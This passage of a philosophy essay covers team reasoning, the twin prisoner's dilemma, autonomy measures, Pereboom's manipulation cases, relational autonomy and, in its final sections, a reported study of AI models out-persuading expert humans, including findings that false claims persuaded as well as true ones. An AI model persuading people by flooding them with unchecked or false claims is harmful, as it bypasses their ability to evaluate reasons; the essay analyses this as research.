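Suppose moving the table is worth 3 to each of them, lifting alone is worth −1 to the lifter, and not lifting is worth 0. If Carmen thinks Idris will lift with probability *p*, lifting is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) to her, or 4*p* − 1, so she should lift if *p* is greater than 1/4.

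This is good advice for someone who already has a figure for *p*. But Idris is trying to decide too, and what he does depends on what he expects from her. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's choice is the best reply to the other's. This situation has two Nash equilibria in which nobody acts at random. In one, both lift. In the other, neither does, because neither person gains by being the only one to lift.

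Lifting alone hurts, so we might explain their hesitation by the risk. The Hi-Lo game removes that explanation. Two people choose High or Low without talking to each other:

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **You choose Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Carmen and Idris might play this game if they had agreed to meet for lunch but forgotten to say at which of two cafés, and both knew that one was much better. Nearly everyone thinks they should obviously go to the better café. But standard game theory implies only that Carmen should choose High if she expects Idris to choose High, and Low if she expects him to choose Low. Idris reasons the same way about her, so neither gives the other a reason to start with High.

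Both choosing High is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. *Team Reasoning* describes a third, in which each person chooses High, the better option, with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3. When the other person does this, High and Low are both worth 2/3 on average, so neither person gains by changing. Both do worse in this equilibrium than if they both always chose Low.

### Thinking as "we"

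The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden thought the difficulty came from the question each player asks. Someone who asks "What should I do?" needs a prediction about the other person. Someone who asks "What should we do?" can compare whole combinations of choices. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Bacharach's account, in which a person works out the best feasible combination of actions for all the members of her team and "then does her part in it". *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) sets out this kind of reasoning as inferences from explicit premises. In roughly that style, Carmen could reason as follows:

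1. Idris and I are a team.
2. We want the result that is best for the two of us.
3. If we both choose High, we get that result, and no other combination is as good.
4. So we should both choose High.
5. So I should choose High.

None of the premises is about what Idris will do. The conclusion is about the pair, and Carmen works out from it what she should do herself. According to Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, several philosophers and economists since 1980 have argued that such puzzles come from treating only individuals as agents.

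People could also choose High without thinking as "we". If Carmen imagines that Idris picks at random, High is worth 1 to her on average and Low only 0.5, so she chooses High. If he imagines that she reasons like this, he chooses High too. Economists call this level-*n* reasoning, and because of it, the popularity of High isn't enough to show that people reason as teams. But level-*n* reasoning requires somebody to underestimate the other player. If Carmen knew that Idris was thinking as carefully as she was, she would have no reason to imagine him picking at random.

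Another objection is that team reasoning can justify too much. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) argues that for any Pareto-optimal outcome, we can invent a team goal that justifies it. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose Carmen and Idris could get 2 each, or she could get 0 and he could get 3. A team that gave his gains ten times as much weight as hers would score the equal outcome at 22 and the unequal one at 30, so it would tell her to accept nothing. This hardly matters in Hi-Lo, since High is better for both. In other cases, a person who reasons as "we" needs to know who chose the team's goal.

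She also needs the other person to be on the team. Sugden, whom *What Is Team Reasoning?* also quotes, thinks people form a team only to the extent that they see themselves as belonging to one. (He and Bacharach disagree about what people should do when they aren't sure of one another.) If Sugden is right, Carmen can't make Idris part of a team just by thinking "we" on her own. The physical facts in the kitchen don't settle whether to treat the pair as one agent, but Sugden's view suggests that it is reasonable to do so once Carmen and Idris have each accepted a part in a shared plan.

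### A twin who chooses as you do

In the prisoner's dilemma, what is best for the pair differs from what is best for each person, whatever the other does. Each player can cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Team Reasoning*, and the row player's listed first, the table is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

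Defecting gains you 1 whatever the other player does. Yet if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each instead of 2.

In the twin version, Carmen plays against an exact copy of herself in another room. The copy has the same memories, sees the same table and thinks the same way, so it will choose whatever she chooses. Neither can send the other a message.

Under causal decision theory, she should defect, because nothing she does now can affect what happens in the other room. Defecting gets her 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects.

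Under non-causal theories, she should cooperate. Since she and her copy always make the same choice, she gets 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If it matches her choice with probability *q*, whichever choice she makes, she gets an average of 2*q* by cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, by defecting. Cooperating is better if *q* is more than 3/4.

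This is the disagreement over Newcomb's problem again, with a second player in place of the predictor. It arises because Carmen can infer from her own choice what the copy will do. Trusting the other player isn't enough to produce it. Suppose Idris cooperates nine times in ten, regardless of what she does. Carmen then gets 1.8 on average if she cooperates and 2.8 if she defects, so she should defect under both kinds of theory.

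The non-causal verdict that Carmen should cooperate can rest on two different ideas. In evidential decision theory, she should cooperate because doing so would be good evidence that the copy cooperates too, whether or not she thinks of the copy's choice as hers. Other theorists think she is deciding what a way of thinking produces wherever it occurs, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of two robots that run the same program. On that view, her frame has only two rows, "we both cooperate" and "we both defect", and she can ensure mutual cooperation.

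Carmen and her copy shouldn't get the four rows that she and Idris had, because two of the combinations can't happen. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* similarly warns that teams make sense only for agents that don't overlap. Combining an agent with itself would produce a team that could make one choice in two contradictory ways, and no possible world would fit both.

I find the non-causal verdict more convincing for exact copies, because a Carmen who reasons her way to defecting can expect her copy to have done the same. But exact copies are a poor model for Carmen and Idris. They have had different experiences and have different reasons for wanting the table moved, so she can't conclude from her decision alone that he will lift too.

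### Whose option it is

If Carmen counts moving the table as her own option, she overstates her power. She might invite eight people to dinner in the front room and then be unable to move the table there because Idris has gone to his sister's. She would also be treating his choice as hers to make, and if he used his own freedom to refuse, she would see his refusal as a fault in her equipment.

On Berlin's view, Idris doesn't take away Carmen's liberty by declining to help, since he isn't stopping her from doing anything she could otherwise do. On Sen's view, she has less real freedom if nobody will lift the other end. Sen's point seems true, but the obstacle is another person's freedom to say no, so we can't remove it as we might remove a lock.

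Treating Idris as part of the fixed surroundings has the opposite fault. If Carmen assumes a one-in-five chance that he will lift, she should leave the table alone. But that chance isn't fixed like the table's weight of 110 kilograms. It might rise to nearly one if she asked him. She could explain why she wants the table moved, offer to help with his wardrobe or suggest that they lift on the count of three. Similarly, if Ruth had taken her husband's willingness to move as given, like the rents in the new city, she would have missed the chance to settle it with him.

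So moving the table is best described as an option Carmen and Idris have jointly. Carmen's own options are to ask, to promise and to lift her end. A game theorist's payoff matrix lists these separately from Idris's options, which allows for the possibility that he refuses. Team reasoning explains how they can still choose as a pair when both accept the plan. Neither has the option of moving the table alone, but unless they have it together, we can't explain what they failed to do if they both just stood there.

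### Depending on people who could refuse

If Carmen were strong enough to carry the table herself, she wouldn't have to ask for help. Pearson's proposed measure of autonomy would count this as a gain. Pearson defines autonomy as the ability to do something by yourself, and an activity's "capability footprint" as the volume of physical space it requires. If the footprint contains other agents, or equipment that other agents maintain, you don't do the activity autonomously.

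Most people can open a door autonomously. They can also flip a light switch by themselves, but the light comes on only because other people maintain the wiring and the power stations. Navigating by satellite depends on the satellites' operators, who could decide to shut them down. Navigating with a map and compass depends on the molten iron in the earth's core, which is much larger than a satellite but doesn't make decisions.

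Pearson thinks that depending on agents reduces your autonomy if they could decide to stop you. Breathing depends on plants, but there is little chance that they will all stop producing oxygen. In an ideal market, other firms would replace any that refused to serve you, so you could treat them all as part of the environment. Carmen is therefore in a different position if she can ring any of thirty removal firms than if only Idris can help. The people at any one firm could refuse, but she needs only one firm to agree.

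This gives us a practical reason to draw the line between people and surroundings in one place instead of another, which the frames alone did not. It also resembles the worry about kindly masters, since in both cases the trouble is that one person's goodwill is hard to replace.

Pearson also proposes measuring a whole life by counting the activities that sustain a person and give her life meaning, then dividing by the combined footprint of those that depend on others. A hermit with stone tools has a small footprint but can do very little, so he doesn't necessarily score higher than other people. Pearson wants people to be able to make and repair more of what they need, and prefers a future where everyone is augmented to one where a single AI looks after everybody. A critic replied that Pearson's reasons, such as protection against disasters and bad governments, show only that autonomy is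 useful for getting other things.

Physical volume seems the wrong thing to divide by. A navigation satellite adds thousands of kilometres to Carmen's footprint and Idris adds only one flight of stairs, but Idris is far more likely than the satellite to be unavailable when she needs him.

The measure also treats every dependence on someone who could refuse as a drawback. That is reasonable for moving furniture, since a trolley would do the job as well as a neighbour, but some activities need another person who is free to refuse. Carmen couldn't play a duet alone however strong she was, or have a friendship with someone who had no choice about it. With more power, she wouldn't need Idris's help to lift the table, but if she wanted his company, he would still have to decide whether to come downstairs.

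## A choice that someone else has arranged

Carmen can influence whether Idris comes downstairs by asking him, reminding him that she fed his cat all August, or telling him falsely that there is cake. He still decides whether to come, and most people would say he decides freely, though with some doubts if she lied to him. But suppose she could press a button that made him more sociable for an hour. He would come down for reasons that seemed good to him, and he would never know that she had arranged it.

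The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a case like the button to argue that if determinism is true, nobody has the free will that moral responsibility requires. Like Strawson, he means responsibility in the sense of basic desert, on which blame can be fair even if it does no good. Strawson argued from a general rule about what responsibility requires, while Pereboom starts with one person who seems not to be responsible and asks how the rest of us differ.

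### Four versions of Professor Plum

In every version, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain. Causes beyond his control determine his decision, yet he meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. His desire to kill her isn't irresistible, and it is a desire he wants to act on. He would have decided differently if his reasons had been different in certain ways, and he sometimes lets moral reasons restrain him. Caruso, in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, quotes the four cases in full. In brief, they are:

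1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know he will decide to kill White as a result. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to be selfish much of the time, so that he would make this decision in these circumstances. They haven't interfered since.
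3. Plum's community trained him to be just as selfish, before he was old enough to do anything about it.
4. Plum is just as selfish but had a normal upbringing. The past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. If so, it would be strange for Plum to become responsible in Case 2 merely because the neuroscientists acted decades before the murder instead of seconds before it. Pereboom also finds no relevant difference between Cases 2 and 3, or between Cases 3 and 4. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and that nobody in a deterministic world is.

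Some philosophers think it matters that other people set out to shape Plum in the earlier cases and nobody does in Case 4. Pereboom answers that if a machine that formed by chance affected Plum exactly as the neuroscientists do, Plum would seem no more responsible. His explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what Plum decides in all four cases. Like Strawson, he doesn't think the kind of indeterminism Kane describes would help.

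### Running the cases backwards

In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014), the compatibilist Michael McKenna accepts that no difference between neighbouring cases matters, but he works backwards from Case 4. In that case, Plum is much like anyone we might meet. He can feel remorse, pride and gratitude, and he grew up as other people do. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism shouldn't assume either that he is responsible or that he isn't. If the differences don't matter, she should be equally undecided about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1.

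McKenna calls this a hard-line reply because it casts doubt on what seems obvious about the button. He claims only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks freedom and responsibility in Case 1, not that Plum has them. He thinks this is enough, since Pereboom's argument needs the premise that Plum isn't responsible.

Pereboom replies that an undecided person should be open to new considerations, and that Case 1 is one, since we often use a clear case to settle an unclear one. McKenna grants this, and agrees that Case 1 should make her somewhat more inclined to think Plum isn't responsible in Case 4. But he thinks other cases should make her less inclined to think so. In one, Ann spends part of her childhood watching a parent suffer through early and brutal chemotherapy and slowly die. She grows up determined not to waste her life. She didn't choose the experience that gave her this attitude, but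 she regards it as a source of her freedom, and McKenna expects most people to agree. Pereboom accepts that such cases count against his view to some extent.

Ann's case may be weaker than it looks, because her good values may make us readier to call her free. JoJo, the dictator's son, also got his values from a childhood he didn't choose, and people tend to excuse him a little. Our reactions may therefore depend on whether someone can see what is right, as Wolf thinks. If so, we can learn little about determinism from either Ann or Plum.

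At most, Pereboom's comparisons show that the four Plums are either all responsible or all not responsible. People differ on whether they are surer that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 or that he is responsible in Case 4. The comparisons also show this only if no step between cases makes any difference to Plum's responsibility. If responsibility comes in degrees, each step might make him slightly more responsible, and Case 4 could be quite far from Case 1. Pereboom denies that any step adds responsibility, but it is easier to believe that a step adds a little than that it adds none.

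### Whose reasoning it was

Fischer thinks there may be a relevant difference between Cases 1 and 2. McKenna calls this a soft-line reply. On the test that Fischer developed with Ravizza, the process behind an action must respond to reasons, as Ruth's deliberation about the job did, and must be the person's own. To meet the second requirement, a person must take responsibility for the way she reasons. She must see that her choices affect the world and accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also base these beliefs appropriately on evidence, which is meant to exclude beliefs that somebody has implanted.

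Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, suggests that Plum has taken responsibility for his ordinary reasoning but not for whatever the button starts. In Case 2, Plum reasons in his own way from a bad start. Everyone begins with dispositions they didn't choose, and Fischer thinks responsibility depends on what people do with them. He says he is uncertain, and at times leans towards the view that Plum may be responsible even in Case 1.

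In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the button to everyday influences. People behave worse after bad news, and some studies suggest that they judge others more harshly when something smells disgusting, yet we still consider their reasoning their own. If the button makes Plum's reasoning no longer his, a bad smell apparently could too, and Fischer wouldn't want responsibility to be lost so easily.

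Pereboom also adds details to show that Plum still responds to reasons. Suppose it takes 15 units of selfishness to guarantee the murder today, and the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just had an unexpectedly large pay rise, the murder would have required 16, so he would have spared White. A pay rise seems more likely to improve Plum's mood than to give him a reason to spare White, but Pereboom could easily pick a better example, such as Plum learning that White had small children.

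These details make it hard to see how the button could deprive Plum of his own reasoning. Buckareff goes further than Fischer in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that Plum isn't exercising intentional agency at all when someone manipulates him directly. This is hard to accept, because Plum thinks about his situation, decides to kill someone and does so.

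Eddy Nahmias pointed out another possible difference. We tend to assume that if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would have turned up the dose. Whether White dies would then not depend on what Plum was like, just as Ines's total didn't depend on her work when the AI topped it up. A bad smell, by contrast, doesn't get stronger when someone stays polite. Pereboom removes this difference by supposing that the neuroscientists' equipment can't produce more than 15 units. This saves his argument, but many real manipulators do adjust when their first attempt fails, and that is a good reason to fear them whether or not determinism is true.

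### A friend's advice

We need to tell good influences from bad ones even if Pereboom is right about basic desert. Suppose Marek has £4,000 in savings, and his brother wants to borrow it to open a café. Marek's friend Dora advises him not to lend it. We could model her advice as a constraint on Marek's options, an input to his deliberation or part of Marek himself.

Dora's disapproval is a constraint if Marek treats it as a fixed fact about his situation. If he lends the money, she will be cross at Christmas, so he can't lend it with her blessing. This needn't make him less free in any way that matters, since friends are allowed to be cross. It would be worse if she falsely told him that the bank wouldn't release his savings until June. He could still withdraw the money but, like Nora with the safe, he wouldn't know that he could.

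Dora's advice is an input if she gives Marek something to think about, for example that his brother has already opened two cafés and closed both. Marek can check this, and he can discount it if he remembers that Dora has never liked his brother. If the cafés had done well, the same conversation would have left him more willing to lend the money, so he is responding to reasons, and she has helped him do it.

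After thirty years of friendship, Dora's advice is also part of how Marek thinks. When he is unsure, he asks himself what he would tell a stranger to do, a habit he picked up from her. He would do so even if she were abroad and knew nothing about the loan. Removing her influence would leave him with one fewer way to think about the loan, and it is hard to see how that would make him freer.

The description we use depends partly on what we want to explain, as it did with Carmen and the table. But an influence can help or harm someone in any of these places. If Dora had spent years telling Marek that he was hopeless with money, that could have become part of him too.

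John Christman's historical test is useful for influences that have become part of a person. Under the conditions Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when he attended to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if he had. This lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. According to Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), Christman started from theories like Frankfurt's and added a person's history to deal with problems those theories faced.

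If Marek looked back at how he became cautious about lending, he would probably be grateful to Dora. He would feel differently if he learned that she had been running his brother down for years because she hoped to borrow the money herself. The test could distinguish Plum's button from an ordinary upbringing, because Plum might well have objected to the button if he had known about it. But the neuroscientists in Case 2 could have programmed him to approve of being programmed, and Christman would then have to say that this inhibited his reflection. JoJo is a harder case because he might think carefully about his father's lessons and still approve of them. To say whether his upbringing prevented him from reflecting or only supplied his conclusions, we need some idea of how people learn to reflect.

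### Learning to choose from other people

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the 2000 essay collection *Relational Autonomy*, use that term for a family of views on which people are socially embedded and form their identities in relationships with others. A child learns to deliberate in a language other people taught her, from adults who ask why she did something and listen to the answer. She could hardly deliberate at all without these influences, so removing them wouldn't make her choices more her own.

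Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of autonomy outside all external influence "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli proposes that autonomy lies on a scale from 0 (complete determination) to 1 (self-determination), and that a person's position on it changes with her surroundings. This is a sensible way to think about Marek, who may decide better after talking with Dora than alone at midnight. But we would still need a test like Christman's to tell which surroundings increase his autonomy and which reduce it.

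Dependence on others also makes people vulnerable to them. In her essay in the collection, Stoljar discusses women whose preferences come from oppressive ideas about how women should behave. A woman may hold such preferences sincerely and after some thought, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with them by looking only at how she reflects. Some relational theorists therefore think that a person is autonomous only if her values, or the way others treat her, meet certain conditions. This view risks letting others overrule her choices in the name of her autonomy.

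Relational theories give good reason to reject the claim that human freedom requires independence from everything external. They don't refute Pereboom, who can agree that Plum learned to reason from his community and still deny that Plum deserves blame for what it taught him. They also don't show that every possible agent needs other people. Morriston's Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence without any cause, could presumably deliberate from the start.

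### Persuasion by people and machines

Dora's influence on Marek would be hard to measure, but researchers can measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated her agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated her agreement again. Nobody told her whether the persuader was a person or one of six AI models. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

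The table shows how many points each group of humans shifted opinions compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI models shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

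The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did about one point better than before, which could easily be due to chance.

Limiting the AI made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

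The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

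### Reasons or a flood of claims

Some of the results suggest that the AI persuaded people by giving them reasons. In the opinion experiments, the models were told to focus on information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, by nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding the AI was.

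But false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The AI may still have persuaded people through their reasoning. If Dora had invented the two failed cafés, Marek could have reasoned sensibly from what she told him. Her lie would have given him false information to deliberate with, whereas Plum's button changes the deliberation itself. Both arrange someone's choice, but a test of whether people respond to apparent reasons won't detect the lie.

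Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for the effect of the number of claims, and their data don't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. More claims may raise the chance that a particular person finds one of them convincing. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. People are responding to what the claims say in the first two explanations, but may barely be considering the content in the third, although judging a case by its length is a shortcut that someone with little time might reasonably take.

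To apply Fischer and Ravizza's first requirement, we would need to know whether people would have kept their old opinions if the arguments had been bad. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of claims the same but making half of them irrelevant. If people's opinions changed just as much, the number of claims would seem to be what persuaded them. For Christman's test, researchers could show people which claims were false and ask whether they were still content with how their opinions had changed.

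The follow-up is weak evidence that the AI didn't rely on people thinking shallowly more than the humans did. Opinions that people form with less thought tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' effect. At the follow-up, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans'.

The persuaders were all strangers to the paid volunteers and communicated with them only in text. A friend like Dora might be much more persuasive than any of them. Repeated conversations with an AI could also have different effects from a single one, especially if people began to pick up its way of weighing things, as Marek picked up Dora's. Outside an experiment, the company that builds a model can decide which positions the model will argue for, and so can influence which options people hear a good case for before any conversation starts.

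The unrestricted AI in these conversations didn't have the human limits of the people listening to it. Thirty-seven claims in about 14 minutes is more than two a minute, and few people could check them at that speed while writing replies. Giving people longer to decide might protect them, although Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this. Marek had only one claim to check, and he could ring his brother's old landlord before he answered.
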